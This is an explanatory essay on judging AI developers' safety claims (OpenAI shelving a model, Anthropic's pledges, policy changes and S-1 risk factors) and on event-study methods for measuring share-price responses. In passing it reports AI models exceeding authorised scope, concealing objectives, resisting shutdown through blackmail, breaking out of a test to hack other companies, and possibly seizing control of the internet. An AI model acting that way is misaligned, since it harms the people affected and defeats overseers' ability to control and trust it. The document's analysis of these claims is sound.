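Asking the questions in this order saves work. If a tester with full access and no stake in the answer has confirmed a claim, the developer's motives hardly matter. If nobody can check the claim, the answers to the questions about cost and less safe developers show whether it is a signal or cheap talk. A good record can make even cheap talk worth hearing, because a developer that expects to make many more statements has a reputation to lose. The question about self-interest comes last because nearly every public statement, true or false, benefits the company that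 makes it.

### Four statements from 2026

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Outsiders can check whether the model was released, but they can't check the reason it was held back unless OpenAI gives them access. The decision probably lost OpenAI sales at a bad moment, since Zvi Mowshowitz judged after the S-1 appeared that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on offer. The loss may have been brief, because he was already waiting for OpenAI's version 6.2.

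A careless developer might have released Astra anyway, but a developer with a disappointing model might prefer to say that it was unsafe. OpenAI's stated reason makes the second possibility less likely, because businesses that hand work to AI agents do not want to hear that its latest one exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's record is little help. It held back GPT-2 in 2019 and later released it with few consequences, which fits either sensible caution or good publicity. OpenAI's statement that it held Astra back deserves belief, and the reason is plausible, but only the test results could show how badly the model behaved and how often.

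The pledges to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would test models from inside the company, date from 12 September. Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The pledge was easy to make, but keeping it could do a developer a lot of harm, and more if the developer has something to hide, so it could become a signal of the kind that Spence described. Whether it does depends on the terms, because an evaluator who is picked by the company and needs its permission to publish is little threat to a careless developer.

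Both companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary too. A month later, thezvi still listed embedded evaluators as something Anthropic would do in the future. Investors can judge whether the pledge has led to action by looking for the evaluators' names, the date they started and a finding that the company would rather not have published.

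Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to the abilities of its models. It used to contain a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It may seldom have such a lead, since according to Yeni Şafak, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead in the market for long.

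A company gives up the most by pausing when rivals are close, so a pause then would reveal a great deal about its priorities. The new condition removes those cases from the promise. The best defence of the change is that a lone pause could let a less careful company take the lead, and that investors learn more from a narrow promise that Anthropic would keep than from a broad one that it would abandon under pressure. That argument is reasonable, but it implies that the old promise was weaker than it looked.

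The revision shows that Anthropic can change its commitments when they become inconvenient, so the credibility of every later promise depends heavily on who could stop the company from doing so. An independent trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic describes the trust's members as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas including AI safety. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Some later evidence favours Anthropic. It announced a training delay of at least six weeks in November, and UA.News reports that it is considering another change to the policy, this time to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

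System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes rate the risk from misalignment as "low", which can mean several things. A model that does something harmful once in 10 million tasks has a low rate of harm per task, but if customers give it 100 million tasks a day, it does something harmful ten times a day. A rating is much more informative if the developer also states which results would have led to "moderate", and if outsiders have repeated the tests.

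Anthropic itself gives investors reasons to be careful with such ratings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The question about less safe developers then applies to the models too, because passing a test proves little if a badly misaligned model would also pass it. Anthropic's models also do some of its safety research, and the company warns that misbehaviour could undermine that work.

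Investors can partly check a developer's risk ratings against later incidents. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents in its S-1 as an example of what autonomous models can do unintentionally. Investors can look up how the system cards for the models involved rated the risk beforehand. Without that comparison or an outside test, a "low" rating is an informed opinion from an interested party, and a less safe developer could easily publish the same rating.

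### What Anthropic tells the public and what it tells investors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". Boston 25 News reports that in the same month he said AI might be only six to twelve months from being able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the internet.

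Six weeks later, Anthropic's S-1 described the same technology to investors in a different tone. As thezvi reads it, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Anthropic also tells investors that development could outpace its safeguards, but it presents this mainly as a business risk, because it could lead to incidents, regulation and reputational damage.

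On pacing, the S-1 and Amodei's essay agree more than their tone suggests. Of the three steps, Anthropic promised to take only one by itself, the evaluators. thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will do no more than this unless the whole industry slows down, which is the position Amodei had already taken in the essay. Amodei's unconditional promise of 19 November is hard to reconcile with either document.

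thezvi also makes a broader charge. He says that Anthropic plays down the danger, and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. In his view the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

The S-1's grammar partly supports him. Anthropic uses the active voice to say that advanced systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it puts the conditions in the passive. The danger arises if the systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with a lot of autonomy, which leaves unclear who would be at fault. The relevant passages also give no dates or probabilities for these dangers, whereas Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800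 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors, and he calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

However, the charge that Anthropic treats alignment as an ordinary problem is too strong. It tells investors that models could resist shutdown and even resort to blackmail to keep operating, according to CBS News, and that self-improvement could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or repair. It also writes that "our models" increasingly perform its research and might operate outside its intended controls. Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

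The best reply to thezvi is that a prospectus serves a different purpose from an essay. Its risk factors tell buyers how they could lose money, and investors can sue over material errors, so lawyers have reason to remove both vivid forecasts and promises the company might not keep. An essayist can argue for a policy and give personal odds. Anthropic also knew that potential investors could read Amodei's essays, so a milder prospectus could hardly hide his opinions. This explains the missing forecasts well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company says so little about what it would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic could have described past decisions without promising anything about future ones.

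Asking who gains from each of the remaining statements helps to sort them. When Amodei addresses governments, he wants them to act quickly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a wise but very slow tree, and says that in four years AI has gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. When Anthropic sells shares, it wants a high price, and it also tells investors that its models write a large and growing proportion of its code. The claim serves both purposes, because a minister can take it as a sign of danger and an investor as a sign of rapid growth. Repeating it to both audiences therefore adds little to its credibility.

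General warnings in a prospectus also deserve less weight. They help protect the company if things go wrong, so even a careless developer with good lawyers would include them. It is harder to find a selfish reason for admitting a specific failure, such as not noticing immediately that development had sped up. Anthropic admitted this in the amended filing. It also told investors that it might soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though none of its current models had done so, and that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. A company that wanted only to impress the market would have had little reason to disclose this limit on its central plan.

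## Measuring how share prices respond to safety statements

An event study estimates how much an announcement moved a share price. It compares the share's return around the announcement with the return expected without it, and the difference is the abnormal return. A false safety claim can produce as large an abnormal return as a true one if investors believe it.

### The procedure

1. *Date the news.* Find the first moment at which investors could trade on the statement. If a developer publishes an essay on a Saturday, that is the next opening of the market.
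2. *Choose a window.* One day is common, and many researchers add a day or two on either side. A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions but lets in more unrelated news.
3. *Estimate the expected return.* Take perhaps 250 trading days that end before the window and fit a straight line relating the share's daily returns to the market's. The slope, β (beta), is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. The intercept, α (alpha), is the share's usual return on a day when the market stays flat.
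4. *Compute the abnormal return* for each day: AR = R − (α + βRm), where R is the share's return and Rm is the market's.
5. *Add up the abnormal returns* over the days in the window. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
6. *Compare the sum with normal variation.* If σ is the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days, the standard deviation over n days is σ√n. Chance alone produces a sum more than twice that size, up or down, about one time in 20.

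### Monday 14 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for slower AI development, on Saturday 12 September. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, backed it the same weekend. American investors could not trade on the news until Monday, hours after markets in Tokyo and Seoul had opened.

News reports from a volatile day mix closing prices with mid-session prices, so the table separates them. The closing moves for Nvidia, SoftBank and three of the software firms come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the other closing moves come from Asianet Newsable's *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips*. The mid-session figures come from Mint's *US market crash*, Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026), ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls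 For A Global Slowdown* (2026) and Roytburg.

| Company | Closing move | Move during the day |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | −3.4% | −4.3% at its lowest |
| AMD (chips) | −4.4% | −6.5% at its lowest |
| Intel (chips) | down more than 5% | −8% at its lowest |
| Micron (memory chips) | down more than 5% | −6% in early trading |
| SoftBank (investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% in Tokyo | −13.2% at its lowest |
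| Microsoft | – | +1.6% in the morning |
| Alphabet | – | almost +2% in the morning |
| Meta | – | about +1.4% in the morning |
| ServiceNow (software) | +7.4% | – |
| Autodesk (software) | +7.8% | +4.4% at 10 a.m. |
| Intuit (software) | +5.5% | +5.6% at 10 a.m. |
| Adobe (software) | +5.3% | +3% at 10 a.m. |

Chipmakers recovered part of their losses before the close, while Autodesk and Adobe kept rising. Using Intel's low in the formula would overstate its loss by up to 3 percentage points. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79 per cent, so both companies probably kept their morning gains. Microsoft belongs to the technology sector, which fell 1.67 per cent, but that sector also includes chipmakers, so its fall is a poor guide to how Microsoft's shares closed.

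Nvidia's shares, for example, fell 3.4 per cent on a day when the S&P 500, the usual measure of the American market, fell 0.48 per cent. A full study would estimate Nvidia's alpha and beta from past returns, but this example assumes an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.7. The expected return is then 1.7 × −0.48 = −0.8 per cent, and the abnormal return is −3.4 − (−0.8) = −2.6 per cent. On these assumptions, the market's decline accounts for about a quarter of the fall in Nvidia's shares.

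If the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal returns is 2 per cent, an abnormal return of −2.6 per cent is 1.3 standard deviations below zero. If those returns follow a bell curve, moves at least that large in either direction happen on about one day in five, so Nvidia's fall is by itself weak evidence that the essay had any effect.

Returns on other days show the same thing without the bell curve. Los Angeles Times' *The worst day for Nvidia's stock since last spring* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 5.5 per cent on 26 February, after publishing excellent results, while the S&P 500 lost 0.5 per cent. With the same beta, that is an abnormal return of about −4.6 per cent. Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026) reports that on 12 November, when Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, the shares fell 4.3 per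 cent and the index 0.4 per cent, which gives an abnormal return of −3.6 per cent. But a large fall need not be very abnormal. Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025) reports that on a day in December 2025 Nvidia lost 3.8 per cent, more than on 14 September, but the index lost 1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return was only −1.8 per cent.

### Why adding more chipmakers helps less than it seems

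One remedy is to look at several companies, since a coincidence is less likely to affect four than one. Shares in Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Micron fell by an average of 4.45 per cent, if we count Intel's and Micron's losses as exactly 5 per cent. If all four have a beta of 1.7, their average abnormal return is −3.6 per cent.

If the four shares moved independently, the standard deviation of their average would be half that of a single share, or 1 per cent. The loss would then be 3.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 3,000 trading days. But chipmakers have many of the same customers and worries, so their abnormal returns tend to rise and fall together. For N shares with the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the standard deviation of the average is

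σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

With N = 4, σ = 2 per cent and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average is 1.67 per cent. The loss is then only 2.2 standard deviations, and chance would produce a move that large on about three days in a hundred. Adding more chipmakers barely helps. Even a hundred would give no more information than two independent shares, because with this correlation the standard deviation of the average can't fall below 1.55 per cent.

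The assumed 2 per cent may also be too low for the chip industry in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that an index of American chip shares fell 12 per cent in two sessions in early July, and attributes the fall to investors moving money from chips to software. The Dow Jones index reached a record at the same time, so the market as a whole doesn't explain the fall. If the daily standard deviation for chipmakers as a group were 1.55 per cent, a 12 per cent fall in two days would be more than five standard deviations, which should almost never happen. If the figure for each share is 3 per cent instead of 2, the four chipmakers' average loss in September is only 1.4 standard deviations, and a move that large would happen about one day in seven.

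The market index is a separate problem because the essay affected it too. On 26 February Nvidia accounted for more than four-fifths of the S&P 500's loss, which implies that it made up roughly 8 per cent of the index. At that weight, Nvidia's fall on 14 September took 0.27 percentage points off the index, more than half of the day's loss. The rest of the index fell by only about 0.23 per cent. Nvidia's abnormal return is −3.0 per cent when measured against the rest, compared with −2.6 per cent against the whole index.

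Removing Nvidia from the index doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same essay may have raised the software shares in the index. The formula requires the return the market would have had if Amodei had published nothing, which nobody observed. If the essay caused the whole fall in the index, the right market return is zero and Nvidia's abnormal return is −3.4 per cent. If other news would have pushed the market down by 1 per cent and the software gains offset part of that fall, Nvidia's abnormal return is −1.7 per cent.

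### Other news from the same days

Investors had other reasons to trade on 14 September. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 90 per cent. Higher bond yields make shares less attractive. That morning, oil rose towards $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline.

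High bond yields and oil prices are weaker rival explanations than the headlines suggest, because what matters in an event study is how much they changed that day. Choe reports that the ten-year yield ended Monday at 4.98 per cent, only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level, and that oil closed 1 per cent higher. Nvidia was down as much at the close as at 10 a.m., although yields and oil prices had both eased in between. They also can't easily explain why software shares rose.

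The effect of Altman's interview with Fortune is much harder to separate from that of the essay, because both were published on the same Saturday and no choice of window can isolate either one. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. This was bad news for SoftBank, whose share price is an imperfect guide to OpenAI's value, because SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its stake to the public. He gave safety as a reason for the delay, so the announcement was also partly a safety statement.

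President Trump responded by playing down the dangers, and wrote on Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If investors had feared that the government would enforce a slowdown, his response should have supported chip shares. It may have made the fall smaller, in which case the abnormal return understates the essay's effect.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the week before Monday's fall. He warned that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times reports that worries about doomsday scenarios soared after he left. A study limited to Monday would miss any investors who sold before then. However, Mint describes a brief rally in chip shares on the Friday, so part of Monday's fall may have only reversed that rise.

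The best evidence that talk of a slowdown moved prices is that software and chip shares moved in opposite directions. On Monday a fund of software shares rose 5 per cent, while a fund of chip shares fell 5.6 per cent. *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*, from Asianet Newsable, gives the chip fund's fall as 5.3 per cent, so even closing figures need checking. Subtracting one return from the other removes much of whatever affected the whole market and leaves a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The gap fits this explanation well, because a slowdown would hurt companies that supply AI developers and help those that fear being replaced by AI. Michael Field, a strategist at Morningstar, called it "a stay of execution" for software firms.

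The pattern doesn't prove that Amodei's call for caution caused investors to move from chips to software, since they made the same move in July without such a call. Software shares had fallen earlier in September, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revived fears for software companies' business, so they might have recovered anyway.

Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12 and 14 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). They rose more than shares in ServiceNow or Autodesk, although slower AI development would not obviously help cybersecurity companies. Some investors therefore seem to have responded to Amodei's warning that AI agents could seize control of the internet, as well as to his proposal to slow down.

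### What investors may have believed

Nvidia's shares can fall because investors think a slowdown has become more likely, even if they still don't expect one. The percentage fall is roughly the increase in the probability of a slowdown multiplied by the percentage loss if one happens. In the earlier example, a slowdown reduced a chip supplier's value from 125 to 100, a loss of one-fifth. If Nvidia would lose the same proportion, an abnormal return of −2.6 per cent means that investors raised the probability of a slowdown by about 13 percentage points, for example from 5 to 18 per cent.

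Several analysts held roughly that view. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading developers had recently started large infrastructure projects. Bank of America told clients to ignore the "noise". It expected the industry to regulate itself and did not expect any intervention that would materially slow spending on AI.

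Investors may also have lowered their forecasts for a reason unrelated to safety. Michael Burry, known for his bets against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and as cover for slowing growth. Someone who agreed with him would also sell chip shares, and might buy software shares if AI looked like a weaker competitor. It is therefore impossible to tell from prices on 14 September whether investors thought Amodei was worried or making excuses.

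They also don't give the effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, neither of which had listed shares at the time. SpaceX did trade that day and fell 2 per cent, which would be an abnormal return of −1.5 per cent if its beta were 1. But SpaceX earns only part of its revenue from AI, and a fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from its ordinary daily movements.

### Whether the losses lasted

The next day, Tuesday 15 September, the S&P 500 fell another 0.5 per cent, to its lowest close in more than a month, and software shares lost some of their gains. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move Mostly Lower On Higher Treasury Yields, Crude Oil Prices* (2026) attributes the fall to higher Treasury yields and a jump of more than 4 per cent in the price of American crude oil. A two-day window would therefore include the effect of Tuesday's oil news in the measured response to the essay, and a three-day window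 would add the effect of Wednesday's interest-rate decision.

Technology shares as a group had recovered within about two weeks. The Nasdaq Composite, an index that includes many technology companies, was at 26,333 before the essay. By 29 September it was at 26,798, a gain of 1.8 per cent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026). Nvidia's shares set a record in October.

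Nvidia's share price doesn't show whether investors overreacted and then corrected themselves, because a loss of 2.6 per cent is too small to track among the shares' ordinary movements. With a daily standard deviation of 2 per cent, Nvidia's cumulative abnormal return over 20 trading days has a standard deviation of 2 × √20 = 8.9 per cent. Nvidia also gave investors new reasons to buy, including the approval on 28 September of another $150 billion of share buybacks, so the shares could have reached their record even if the essay had permanently lowered their value by a few per cent.

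The later falls had other causes. By 11 November Nvidia had dropped 27 per cent from its record, first because investors thought AI shares in general were too expensive and then because the company's board was investigating Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) lists what had worried investors in AI shares for months: high prices, high interest rates, and the prospect of tougher regulation and limits on data centres after Democratic victories in the midterm elections. The list doesn't include developers' warnings, though they may have contributed to the fear of regulation.

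### OpenAI's disclosures in July and September

In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. The incident was arguably more alarming than an essay, since the damage had already happened, but the market as a whole fell little. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Sees Best Day In Nearly A Month* describes a loss of almost 2 per cent in mid-October as the S&P 500's sharpest seven-day drop since late June, so the index cannot have fallen further in any week around the July disclosure. Particular companies could still have had large losses, offset in the index by gains at cybersecurity firms.

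The difference between July and September may come from what investors learned about spending. An accident at one developer doesn't by itself reduce orders for chips, but a proposal from several chief executives to slow down might. This explanation fits the prices, but two episodes are too few to establish it.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shares fell that day, and journalists explained the fall in different ways. Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, links it to the war between the United States and Iran and to a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations. NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%* attributes it to high valuations, bond yields, oil and profit-taking after a strong week, and doesn't mention the model.

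The price moves fit NDTV Profit's explanation better, at least for the largest companies. Intel fell 5.45 per cent and AMD 3.74 per cent, much as they had two weeks earlier. But Meta lost nearly 4 per cent and Microsoft about 2 per cent, whereas both had risen on the morning of 14 September. If investors had again been betting on slower AI progress, these two should have held up better. Meta had gained nearly 13 per cent the week before, which gave its shareholders an ordinary reason to sell. A proper event study would also need the hour when the Journal published its report, because earlier trades can't have been a response to it.

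### Anthropic's own shares

Since 19 November 2026, researchers have been able to study how safety statements affect Anthropic's own shares, but they still have too few prices to do it well. By the close on 4 December, there were ten daily returns after the first day's close. The standard error of an estimated beta is approximately the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns divided by the market's standard deviation and by √n, where n is the number of returns. If the standard deviations are 6 per cent for Anthropic and 1 per cent for the market, the standard error is 6 / (1 × √10) = 1.9. The 6 per cent figure is plausible given how volatile the shares have been. An estimated beta of 1.7 could then easily reflect a true value of 0 or 4.

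This uncertainty can change the sign of the abnormal return. On the morning of 4 December, Anthropic's shares were down 1.6 per cent and the S&P 500 was down 1.1 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*. Anthropic's abnormal return is about −1.1 per cent if its beta is 0.5, but +1.7 per cent if its beta is 3.

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November would be a good test because it was a dated plan from a single listed developer. But if the standard deviation really is 6 per cent, only an abnormal return of more than 12 per cent in one day would clearly stand out, and a modest but real response would go undetected. A year of trading would make the estimate of beta much more precise, but the shares would also have to become less volatile before researchers could learn much from one announcement.

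### Studies of many companies

A study of many companies and many dates can detect effects too small to see on one day. The larger studies of AI and share prices test the effects of related events, such as news about AI risk, boasts about AI, or the release of new models, but none tests the effect of developers' safety statements.

Shen's study of Wall Street Journal articles is the closest in subject, but its daily measures of news do not cover the most relevant category, AI system safety, which includes unreliable models and severe failures. A computer model found 18 recurring narratives in articles from 2016 to 2025, and Shen matched the 14 with clear AI-risk content to the seven kinds of risk in an MIT classification. Only four kinds produced a usable daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

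Shen found that shares exposed to misinformation news earned an extra return, and the result held in all 30 versions of a second test. Investors earn that return for bearing a risk over months, whereas an event study measures the jump or fall in a share's price on the day of an announcement. A safety warning could cause a sharp fall even if investors earned no extra return for bearing the risk.

Shen had expected AI system safety to matter less to investors because most technical failures affect one system and its users. Investors can protect themselves against such failures by owning many different shares. Shen's expectation was reasonable for most of the period, but on 14 September 2026 chipmakers' shares fell together on three continents after a safety statement. If such days become common, the risk will be much harder to diversify away, and a study using 2026 data might reach a different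 result.

The fullest evidence on exaggerated claims comes from China. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied AI washing (overstating what a company's AI does or how much it uses) among companies listed on the mainland between early 2018 and mid-2025. They measured each company's talk by multiplying how often its reports used AI terms by how exaggerated an AI model rated its presentation slides. They measured action by combining patents, spending on AI assets and the pay of technical staff. A company's talk score did not predict its later action score.

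Companies with high scores for AI washing had positive abnormal returns in the three to six months after disclosure and negative ones between six and twelve months. Wen and Guo attribute the reversal to long-term investors, such as social security funds, who visit the companies, notice that their actions don't match their claims, and sell. Analysts then lower their ratings and private investors follow. Wen and Guo also summarise Li's 2025 study of American companies, which found a similar early gain around earnings announcements. Over the next 180 trading days, only companies that had actually invested in AI did well.

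Returns over many months are harder to interpret than returns over a day, because they depend heavily on the benchmark. If AI shares boomed and then faded, companies that talked a lot about AI would show early gains and later losses even if they had told the truth. Wen and Guo try to rule this out with statistical methods that include a comparison around the arrival of ChatGPT, and they report that the pattern remains. Exaggerated safety claims, however, might keep a share price high for much longer than a year. Investors can eventually check claims about capability against a company's sales, but a weak safeguard may go unnoticed until an accident happens.

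There is evidence that share prices respond quickly to model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely each company's share price moved with growth in AI use, using records of paid requests to more than 400 AI models between January 2024 and April 2026. Around releases by frontier developers, the companies most exposed to AI growth outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days, compared with 0.34 per cent in weeks without such a release. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the gap around releases fell to 0.9 per cent and was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by chance up to one time in ten if releases had no effect.

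Borri and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that companies highly exposed to generative AI gained about 5 per cent relative to others after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. In both cases investors were probably responding mainly to what the models could do. But a developer often publishes a new model and its safety tests on the same day, so these figures don't separate the response to a reassuring system card from the response to a better product.

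*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applies event studies to companies' announcements about what their AI agents can do. Gong describes this part of the work as exploratory, and because the announcements are about capability, it doesn't show how safety statements affect share prices.

A direct study would need a list of dated safety statements, chosen before anyone looked at the share prices. Otherwise researchers would tend to pick days such as 14 September, which became famous partly because the market fell, and leave out warnings that nobody traded on. The list would also need to separate warnings from plans to slow down, because they might move the same share in opposite directions.

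Such a study is feasible if the effects are moderately large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 1 per cent on a group of chipmakers, with the usual one-in-20 risk of a false alarm, researchers need about (2.8 × σ)² separate dates, where σ is the group's daily standard deviation in per cent. If each chipmaker's standard deviation is 2 per cent, the group's is 1.55 per cent and researchers need 19 dates. If each chipmaker's is 3 per cent, the group's is about 2.3 per cent and the number rises to 42. Amodei's essay and Altman's interview would count as one date because investors learned of both before the same Monday opening.

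## Estimating the effect on a developer whose shares are not traded

An event study requires prices from just before and just after an announcement. OpenAI is private, so no such prices are available, and any estimate of how a safety statement affected its value has to use a substitute for them.

### What replaces a daily price

| Substitute | Who sets the price | How often | How it can mislead |
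|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | The company and its new investors | Perhaps once or twice a year | The new shares may carry special rights, and the company chooses the moment |
| Employee tender offer | The company and the buyers it approves | Irregularly | Staff who need cash may accept a low price |
| Secondary sale | One seller and one buyer | Irregularly | Deals are small and often secret |
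| An investment fund's own mark (the value it records for its stake) | The fund's managers | Usually every quarter | Managers may carry the last round's price forward |
| Accounting revaluation | The developer, with its auditors | With each set of accounts | A rise in value can appear as a loss |
| Prediction market | People betting on the company's future value | Continuously | A few small bets can move the odds |
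| Listed shareholder | Stock-market investors | Every trading day | The shareholder has other assets and debts |

The gaps between deals can be long. In 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and later that year new investors paid a price implying $157 billion (Insider.gr, *OpenAI*). In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round at $300 billion, and that October it joined a group buying $6.6 billion of shares from employees at $500 billion (CNA, *SoftBank profit more than doubles to $16.6 billion on OpenAI gains*). The next round, in March 2026, valued OpenAI at $852 billion. That valuation is still the latest official one, and it predates the July hack, Amodei's essay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

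Funds' valuations look more current than they are. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $79.6 billion on 31 March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and at $99.6 billion on 30 September, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The $20 billion increase equals what SoftBank paid for more OpenAI shares in April and July. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* confirms that SoftBank wrote its stake neither up nor down in those six months, although listed AI shares came under pressure. Because SoftBank carried the March price forward, its accounts don't show whether the summer's safety incidents affected OpenAI's value.

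Accounting revaluations have a similar weakness. By the end of June, increases in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes and similar liabilities totaled $113.2 billion. An outsider could infer that Anthropic had become much more valuable, but not which news caused the increase.

Prediction markets react within a day. thezvi estimates from them that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent when its third-quarter revenue came out, shortly before it listed. The same method could work for a safety statement about OpenAI if enough people were betting on OpenAI's value, rather than on something else such as its listing date.

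### Why the headline valuation can be too high

A private company's headline valuation applies the price of its newest shares to all its shares. This overstates the company's worth if the newest shares carry special rights that make them more valuable than the others. New investors often negotiate such rights, commonly the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything.

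Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for a tenth of a company, which gives a headline valuation of $100 billion. The company will turn out to be worth either $100 billion or $40 billion, with equal probability, and the investor has first claim on $10 billion of that. The investor's shares are worth $10 billion either way, because a tenth of $100 billion is $10 billion and the first claim recovers the same amount if the company is worth only $40 billion. Ignoring interest, $10 billion is therefore a fair price for them. But the company's expected worth is $70 billion, so the other nine-tenths of the shares are worth $60 billion rather than the $90 billion implied by the headline valuation.

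These rights can also hide the effect of bad news. Suppose a serious safety incident just before the deal cuts the probability of the good outcome from a half to a quarter. The company's expected worth drops to $55 billion, and the other shareholders' part falls by a quarter, to $45 billion. The new investor still gets $10 billion in either outcome, so it would pay the same price and the headline valuation would still be $100 billion.

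Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, compared reported valuations with modelled fair values for 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and valued each class separately. Reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above fair value, and 14 were more than 100 per cent above it. Of the 135 companies, 30 per cent had given recent investors the right to be paid before all other investors, 24 per cent had let them veto a listing at a low price, and 15 per cent had guaranteed them a return if the company listed. Ordinary shares have none of these protections and were overvalued by 56 per cent. At the model's fair values, 65 of the companies were no longer unicorns.

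The result doesn't depend much on which companies are in the sample. An earlier version of the study, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) describes, removed 53 of 116 companies from the list, or 46 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in the final version. The result does depend on the model, because nobody can observe a fair value directly.

Dividing OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 1.48 gives $576 billion, but this is only a guess. The right correction depends on the terms OpenAI gave its investors in March 2026, and its terms have sometimes been unusual. For example, investors in the 2024 round could take their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit company within two years. That right made their shares safer than employees' shares, so the $157 billion valuation from that round probably overstated the value of the whole company.

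### What SoftBank's fall implies about OpenAI

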